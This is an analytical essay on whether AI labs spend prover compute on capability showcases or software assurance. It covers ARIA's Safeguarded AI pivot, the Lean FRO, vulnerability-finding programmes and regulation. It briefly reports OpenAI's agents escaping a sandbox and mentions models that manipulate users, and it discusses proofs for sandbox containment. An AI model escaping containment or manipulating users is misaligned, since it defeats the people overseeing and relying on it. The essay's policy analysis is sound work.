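Moving from 20 units to 80 would cost the lab about $9 million and bring others about $27 million. The lab has no reason to make that move on its own, even if assurance is the more valuable use overall and its managers care about safety. The others could cover the lab's loss and still gain, but they are thousands of separate organisations, and each would prefer that someone else paid.

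The example leaves out how using proof tools to show capability affects other people, through both new mathematics and new dangers. It also treats the two uses as separate, although the 123-library study was good publicity for Claude. A lab may therefore spend more on assurance than the example suggests, particularly on projects that make a good announcement rather than on yearly repairs to old proofs.

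### When mathematics problems stop impressing people

Labs may shift towards assurance partly because success on a benchmark is worth less once it has been solved. Zhou's harness has solved almost every problem in PutnamBench, so a lab gains little prestige when its new prover solves them again. If this halved the value of capability use in the example, from $4\sqrt{c}$ to $2\sqrt{c}$, the lab would divide its computing power equally between capability and assurance, with 50 units for each.

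That result assumes that the lab still spends 100 units on proof tools. If it moved 60 of them to chatbots or video, half of the remaining 40 would go to assurance, the same 20 units as before. The lab could also look for harder mathematics. Since the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind has extended AlphaProof to both harder mathematics and software, with one system for open mathematical problems and another that verified the messaging library libsignal. Saturation gave it a reason to move on from contest problems, but not necessarily to software.

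Famous open problems have become a more controversial target for AI companies since September 2026. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they argue that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

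The medallists argue that famous problems used to serve as landmarks, because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. An AI system can produce the answer without this process, and the medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work properly.

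More than 7,000 people signed “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics” within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the two responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs have already changed the standards of understanding. Mathematicians may need to work together to interpret what an AI system produces, as they already do with very long human proofs. Nguyen's employer benefits from this view, though the historical point is sound. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, published his own reasons for not signing.

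The declaration shows that a lab using proof tools to show capability can lose goodwill among the people it hopes to recruit and whose opinion makes a mathematical result impressive. The effect on sales is probably smaller, because few customers follow disputes about credit in mathematics. The medallists do not ask for safety proofs. To satisfy them, a lab would spend more time on explanation and attribution, and might formalise results more carefully, but none of this would make a power grid or an AI agent safer.

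### Whether software flaws create demand for proofs

Customer demand could change the lab's choice more directly. If AI makes software flaws easy to find, the software's owners may pay for proof that none remain. Keles says growing cybersecurity risk is raising the economic value of formal verification, and notes that Harmonic now offers to verify C programs and hardware designs as well as mathematics.

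AI-written code adds to the demand for proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code. The argument depends on a specification that captures what "correct" means, but it explains why a lab that sells coding agents might want to sell proofs with them.

Anthropic reported in its May 2026 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Mythos Preview had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

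The AI Now Institute quotes its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, as objecting that Anthropic's security claims came with no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing tools. She also said that withholding Mythos Preview served the company's "safety first" image while preventing independent checks. The May figures partly answer the complaint about false positives, but they do not compare the model with older tools on the same code, and Anthropic still chose who could use it.

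The same figures also count against the idea that flaws create demand for proofs, because the shortage is now in repairs. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many reports were recent, so more patches were probably on the way, but a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Proofs do not relieve this shortage if they reveal more bugs, and the 123-library study revealed hundreds. Someone still has to review and release each patch.

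Google is responding to the shortage by automating repairs. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announce automated patches for projects in OSS-Fuzz, the testing programme that supplied the fuzz tests for the 123-library study. They acknowledge that more bug reports mean more work for maintainers. A maintainer who receives a working patch may see no need for a proof as well.

Proofs also have cheaper alternatives for finding bugs that do not crash a program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) looks for code that breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave, for instance by giving a user the wrong permissions. Ordinary fuzzing and theorems that only rule out crashes rarely catch such errors. The paper tests four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A company with a limited budget could start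 with that method, which does not require writing a specification.

In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-created a solver that Amazon uses, points out that people who rely on testing, scanning and patching find many problems but never know whether one more remains. With a proof, they know when they can stop looking for the kind of bug it covers. This matters most for small, widely used components where a single flaw can do great damage, such as a cryptographic library. For a large business application that changes every day, frequent scanning is probably better value. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also recommends pairing verification with methods that scale to larger codebases and deliver results sooner, especially for organisations that invest little in security.

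In the example, paying customers might double the lab's share of the benefit to a half, which would raise assurance to 50 units. If cheaper tools then halved the extra value of a proof, the changes would cancel out and assurance would fall back to 20 units.

### Training on verified code

Proofs about software could also improve the model that writes them. Provers need many formal statements to train on, and software is a large source because each fuzz test can become a theorem to prove or a bug to find. A lab that trained on such theorems would get a better prover, safer libraries and a more capable coding model from the same compute.

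Suppose that each unit spent on assurance also does half as much for capability as a unit spent on capability directly. With the other invented numbers as before, the lab now maximises

$$4\sqrt{100 - a + \tfrac{1}{2}a} + 2\sqrt{a}$$

The lab does best by spending about 67 units on assurance, up from 20. This change has the largest effect of those considered here, and it does not require the lab to care about anyone else.

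The objection is that this training also speeds up general capability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", which writing verified code would also exercise. Learning why a proof of memory safety fails also teaches a model where to attack the program.

How serious this is depends on where the computing power comes from. If the lab moves it from other capability work, the 67 units contribute as much to capability as 33 direct units would. Adding the 33 units still spent directly gives about 67, less than the 80 the lab originally devoted to capability. But if a customer pays for 40 additional units of assurance, capability gains the equivalent of 20 more direct units. Anyone who funds verified code to make AI safer therefore has to ask whether the lab would otherwise have used that computing power for something more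 dangerous.

The estimate of one half is also a guess. Anthropic says Lean helps Claude prove new results in mathematics, but does not say how large the effect is. Practice on repetitive proofs about machine code might teach a model much less about reasoning in general, which would weaken both the incentive and the objection.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The danger of mathematical capability became much more concrete in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These lie in the underlying mathematics. The labs say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

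Both labs reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

With a famous theorem, by contrast, the labs publish the result quickly and, in Anthropic's case, put the whole proof on GitHub. Here they have given up some publicity because disclosure could help attackers. They are also moving up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. In the model's terms, capability use has begun to burden the lab itself, which lowers its value to the lab. Most of the burden still falls on everyone else who has to replace their cryptography.

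The labs defend the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs have a commercial interest in continuing, but their argument is reasonable for weaknesses that already exist, if defenders learn enough to respond.

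Secrecy does create a problem for people who rely on proofs. A computational security proof, such as the one for libsignal, assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. If an AI system finds a fast way to solve one of them, any proof that assumes it is hard remains valid but no longer shows that the scheme is secure. The labs have not named the affected schemes, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement which proofs no longer guarantee security. They can follow the government's advice to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner, and Microsoft's verified ML-KEM code is already available for this.

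## How outsiders can direct lab capacity towards safety

A lab left to itself will probably spend less on assurance than would be best for everyone. Outsiders can change that by paying for the work, making it easier or requiring it. The British research agency ARIA has tried both paying for the work and making it easier in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA cancelled a central part of the programme's plan in 2025 because the labs' models were improving so fast.

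### ARIA's original plan

Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Ammann has since taken over. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids. ARIA hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a proof-checking gatekeeper.

In June 2025, the programme that Ammann now directs offered a single grant of £18 million, about 30% of its budget, for a new British non-profit to do the machine learning. ARIA excluded for-profit companies, and universities that wanted to host the work themselves, because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. A leading AI company could take part only through an affiliated non-profit with its own legal structure and its own board, whose sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about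 the technology served society at large. The winner also had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources.

The grant would have covered a second AlphaProof at public rental prices, but not a general model like Gemini. ARIA already suspected that general models might catch up, since it asked applicants to predict how much their results would improve through ordinary AI progress alone.

### Why ARIA changed course

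In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped the selection. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive "by default" in the labs' own models, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When a colleague suggested stopping at once, the agency's leaders agreed.

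ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and verification, dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems, and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. The reason given on Ammann's programme page is that ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can help attackers as well as legitimate users.) Anthropic later withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but the company made that decision itself, and no gatekeeper that checks proofs was involved.

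In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper system has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. This is a big retreat from the first plan, which would have constrained the most powerful AI systems. The new plan uses those systems to protect other people's software. That helps even if no lab ever adopts a gatekeeper, but it does little about dangers that don't depend on software flaws, such as a model that manipulates its users.

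### The tools ARIA is building

The toolkit is for writing world models and specifications, and for storing and checking proofs about them. It therefore covers the parts of guaranteed safe AI that the labs' provers do not.

The work starts with a common modelling language. Engineers might describe a power line with differential equations, customer demand with probabilities and a controller with program code. To prove something about all three together, they need a language that can express them all. Ammann's programme lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. Most are at universities, and no frontier lab leads any.

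ARIA also wants a database designed for AI agents. It would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and could reject any change submitted without a proof. Suppose one agent adds a power station to a model of a grid while another reroutes a power line, each working on its own copy. When the database merges the copies, it would recheck only what the changes affect. If the combined grid could overload a line, the database would report which limit could be exceeded.

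As agents write more of the proofs, mistakes in specifications and assumptions become the main danger, so another set of tools would help people review them. Such a tool might show the person who wrote the water tank's specification that a permanently empty tank satisfies it. ARIA also funds research on how the people affected by a specification could have a say in which risks it allows.

According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency originally planned to spend £14.2 million on the database and the review tools, so an additional £18 million across the toolkit is a large increase.

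ARIA will give the toolkit away and expects the labs to train their models on it. Dalrymple says in the ARIA interview that frontier companies are eager for hard new training tasks. Verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol would be such a task. The labs would get better provers, and their next models would make ARIA's tools more useful.

The programme ends in late 2027, and someone has to maintain the toolkit after that. Under the original schedule, the non-profit would have taken over the code in August or September 2027, but the non-profit was cancelled. Ammann's revised plan still lists long-term maintenance as an open question.

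### Being able to prove things and choosing to

ARIA was right about the labs' abilities, as the 123-library study showed within a year. But a lab that can prove things about software may still spend most of its computing power on something else. The chance of a safety benefit depends on both ability and use:

$$P(\text{benefit}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{used for safety} \mid \text{able})$$

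Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that models will be able to do the necessary proofs, and a 20% chance that anyone will then use them for a particular safety task. The chance of a benefit is 19%. Spending that makes the ability certain would raise this to 20%, while spending that raises the chance of use to 30% would raise it to 28.5%.

This supports ARIA's decision to stop paying for ability, provided that the new spending makes it more likely that the ability is used. Tools alone may not do that. Even if a lab's prover is excellent, the lab's managers decide what it works on. The cancelled non-profit would also have had a secure place to work on sensitive AI and a board with a duty to the public, among other things that better models do not provide.

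ARIA now pays for use more directly. In May 2026, Ammann's programme opened a £20 million call for three to six "Blue Teams" that will build and verify critical software, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. In each eight-week cycle, a Blue Team builds and verifies software for six weeks, a separate "Red Team" attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. No organisation can serve on both sides.

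One suggested target is the software that manages access to a private network. A proof would have to show that only authorised devices can discover and reach each machine, and that this stays true as the company adds devices, changes keys and revokes access. Another is the software that runs AI models, where a proof might show that one customer cannot see another's data, a result that a lab could use itself.

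ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles that is up to £1.4 million, about half of a typical grant, and teams that rent closed models will pay much of it to the labs. Public funders can therefore buy lab capacity for safety work without the labs having to change their priorities.

The call claims that a robust solution to cyberattacks on software would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. That looks too high, since Anthropic estimates the cost of all cybercrime at about $500 billion a year. But the call estimates that 30% to 40% of the losses come from attacks that do not rely on tricking people or compromising suppliers. Even using Anthropic's figure, those attacks would cost $150 billion to $200 billion a year, so a £20 million programme would pay for itself if it prevented a tiny fraction of the damage.

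There are no results to judge yet. In December 2026, Ammann's programme was still accepting proposals for Blue Teams and had not announced which teams it had chosen.

### Giving labs better problems to train on

Open tools and training tasks can influence a lab without its formal agreement. A public agency or charity pays for them, and whoever writes a task chooses its specification. The lab gets problems with reliable rewards that it would otherwise have to create itself.

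A benchmark cited in the Ammann call illustrates such tasks with 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, the model has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, but on only 27% of those in Lean.

The risk is that the lab trains on the tasks, sells a more capable model and never verifies anything important, in which case the public would have subsidised capability research. An open-source licence makes this more likely because the lab owes nothing in return. A condition such as "publish every proof you find" might help, but a lab that disliked it could avoid it by writing its own tasks.

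A funder can reduce the risk by choosing tasks whose solutions are useful in themselves. For example, if a model in training verifies a firewall that water companies use, and the lab publishes the proof, the companies benefit whatever the lab does next, whereas proving a textbook exercise makes nobody outside the lab safer. Useful tasks take more work to write because someone has to find out what the water companies need.

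### Partnerships with specialist firms

Anthropic's work with Theorem on 123 libraries shows what a lab and a small verification firm can do together. The lab brings a strong model and computing power, and the firm brings people who know how to verify software. The lab also gets evidence that its model is useful for defence. In this case, the specifications came mostly from existing fuzz tests.

The firm and the lab usually share the costs under private terms, so outsiders may not know who paid for what. The firm also depends on the lab, which may be its supplier, its best customer and a future competitor, and can hire away its staff. A firm in that position has good reasons not to publish embarrassing results about the lab's products.

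A funder could pay for a partnership on the condition that someone outside it attacks the verified product and publishes the findings. ARIA's separate Red Team is a useful precedent. The funder could also let the product's users approve the specification. ARIA already requires its Blue Teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, although the teams keep ownership of the software they build.

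### Subsidised and early access

A lab can also give public-interest groups cheap or early access to its models. The lab pays and the group chooses what to verify. In return, the lab gains goodwill, bug reports and perhaps future customers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, includes $100 million in usage credits. According to AI CERTs, Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups.

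That is 25 times as much in credits as in cash, though many open-source projects lack people more than they lack model time. A group that wants to verify its software needs someone to write the specification and review the result, and credits do not pay that person's salary. The credits also cost the lab less than their face value if its list prices include a profit.

The bigger weakness is that the lab chooses who gets access and can end it. A group that criticises the company may worry about losing its credits, even if nobody threatens it. A public body could instead hand out a fixed amount of access that the lab has agreed in advance to provide. This would matter most before a model's public release.

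### An independent checker that uses the labs' models

The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) shows that an outside body can benefit from lab models and still control its own work. It maintains Lean, the proof assistant that several labs use to make their results credible. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes it as a non-profit founded in July 2023 with a five-year mission. Breitner likens its structure to a small start-up with enough money for a few years. Its supporters include the Sloan and Simons foundations and the financier Alex Gerko, who gave $10 million to the FRO and Mathlib in 2025, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *News and Insights*.

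AI models helped find flaws in Lean's kernel several times in 2026. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let malicious code get a false theorem accepted, but only if the code ran in the same process as the kernel. A different bug was behind the false Collatz disproof, after which OpenAI helped the FRO search for more bugs.

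In each case, people at the FRO decided how to change the kernel, and anyone could inspect the change. The FRO could confirm each bug for itself, so OpenAI's reports were useful whether or not OpenAI was trustworthy. It would be harder to protect against a lab that found a bug with an unreleased model and did not report it, though independent kernels reduce that danger.

The Lean FRO roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 includes more work with AI teams that have next-generation models. The FRO also wants ordinary users to routinely recheck proofs with independent kernels. In its Hex project, people write the specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the programs and proofs. Another project, Palomar, is a public registry that records which statement a proof establishes and which libraries it depends on. A regulator could use a similar registry to check what a company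 has proved.

The FRO has some ties to the industry. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) introduces Leonardo de Moura as both the FRO's chief architect and a vice president at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Open code and independent kernels limit how much these ties matter for the correctness of a proof, but an employer could still influence which features the FRO builds first.

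The FRO is also unusually well placed to get help from labs. Every lab that publishes a Lean proof needs people to trust Lean's kernel, so the lab benefits from helping to fix it. A charity seeking help to verify hospital equipment would have less to offer in return.

### What current rules ask for

Laws could give labs a stronger reason to produce safety proofs, but the main rules and proposals rely on tests, reports and outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. Developers must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' escape from a sandbox in July 2026.

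A developer can meet all of these duties without proving a theorem. But under the Act, evaluations should reflect the state of the art, so a future technical standard could perhaps require proofs about some components, such as a sandbox's network settings.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and test results. Anthropic wants a federal law to add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and that a rating and assignment system would stop them from picking the most lenient evaluator.

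Anthropic's chief executive went further in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Amodei also wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a lab could ask for a proof about its sandbox, but none of these measures requires one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats could push an AI bill through after they take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist it.

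This reliance on tests is reasonable for a model's behaviour, because a law requiring proof that a chatbot is harmless would either ban the product or encourage companies to prove something trivial. Relying on tests is less reasonable for the ordinary software around the model, where proofs can already rule out some failures that tests miss.

### Where a proof could fit in a safety case

A proof could enter regulation as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

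Suppose a lab claims that agents in its test environment cannot reach the internet. It could support the claim with:

1. a proof that the listed network settings allow no outside connection;
2. an automatic check that the machines are running those settings;
3. an inspection to confirm that the list includes every machine.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the company already wanted to do. The same could happen to a proof if engineers write it after the design is fixed and choose a specification that the design already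 meets.

### Requiring proofs through purchasing and law

A government department or hospital group could ask its software suppliers for proofs before any law requires them. For example, it might buy a network gateway only if the seller proves that no incoming message can crash it or get past its access rules. The buyer would pay a higher price and, ideally, write the specification with engineers who know how the gateway will be used. A lab would gain a market for its prover, by selling either verified software or model time to the companies that make it.

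SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* argues for an effort on the scale of the Y2K preparations, when organisations repaired software that could not handle dates after 1999. Y2K had a deadline that nobody could postpone. A buyer can create similar but weaker pressure by announcing a year from which it will accept only verified gateways.

A legal requirement would reach companies that no single buyer can influence, and it would spread the cost among all their customers. But it could fail in more ways. Companies might lobby for a weak specification, or the law might still require an outdated one after attackers have found a way around it. Small firms might be unable to afford the proofs, which would leave the market to the labs and their partners.

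Enforcement is another difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a US proposal to require a government agency to evaluate models before release. The agency could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

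Proofs would relieve part of that burden, because a computer can recheck them. But officials would still have to read the specification and confirm that the proof applies to the product on sale. Companies may also refuse to reveal their code. Ammann points to cryptographic methods that might let a company show that it has a valid proof without disclosing its contents, though these methods need more work before they suit large proofs. The specification would still have to be public for outsiders to judge how much assurance the proof gives.

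### Which institution should do what

No single type of institution has everything that this work needs:

| Institution | Computing power | Model access | Independence from the labs | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab team, such as Google DeepMind's | Very large, but other projects compete for it | Full, including unreleased models and their parameters | None | Lasts as long as managers value the work |
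| Public programme, such as ARIA's | Up to about £200,000 per team every eight weeks | Mostly models that anyone can rent or download | High, though it relies on their models | Ends in late 2027 |
| Non-profit, such as the Lean FRO | Small, with some help from labs | Public models, plus occasional help from lab staff | Fairly high, but some staff have industry ties | Five-year mission ends in 2028, and it hopes to become self-sustaining |
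| Start-up, such as Axiom or Theorem | Varies with funding, from $6 million to $200 million raised | Rented and open-weight models, its own, or a partner's | Limited if a lab is its supplier or customer | Depends on investors and sales |

These differences suggest a sensible division of labour. The people who will rely on a system should approve its specification, perhaps with a public programme paying for the experts they need. A lab or start-up can search for the proof, since its motives don't affect whether the proof is valid. A non-profit can maintain the checker, and a separate team can attack the finished product.

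Long-term support is the hardest to arrange. A water company may use the same gateway for twenty years, much longer than ARIA's programme or the FRO's current mission will last. Over that time, the software will change and its proofs will need repair. The purchase contract could require the seller to supply a new proof with every update, and to deposit the code, specification and proofs with a third party in case the seller goes out of business.
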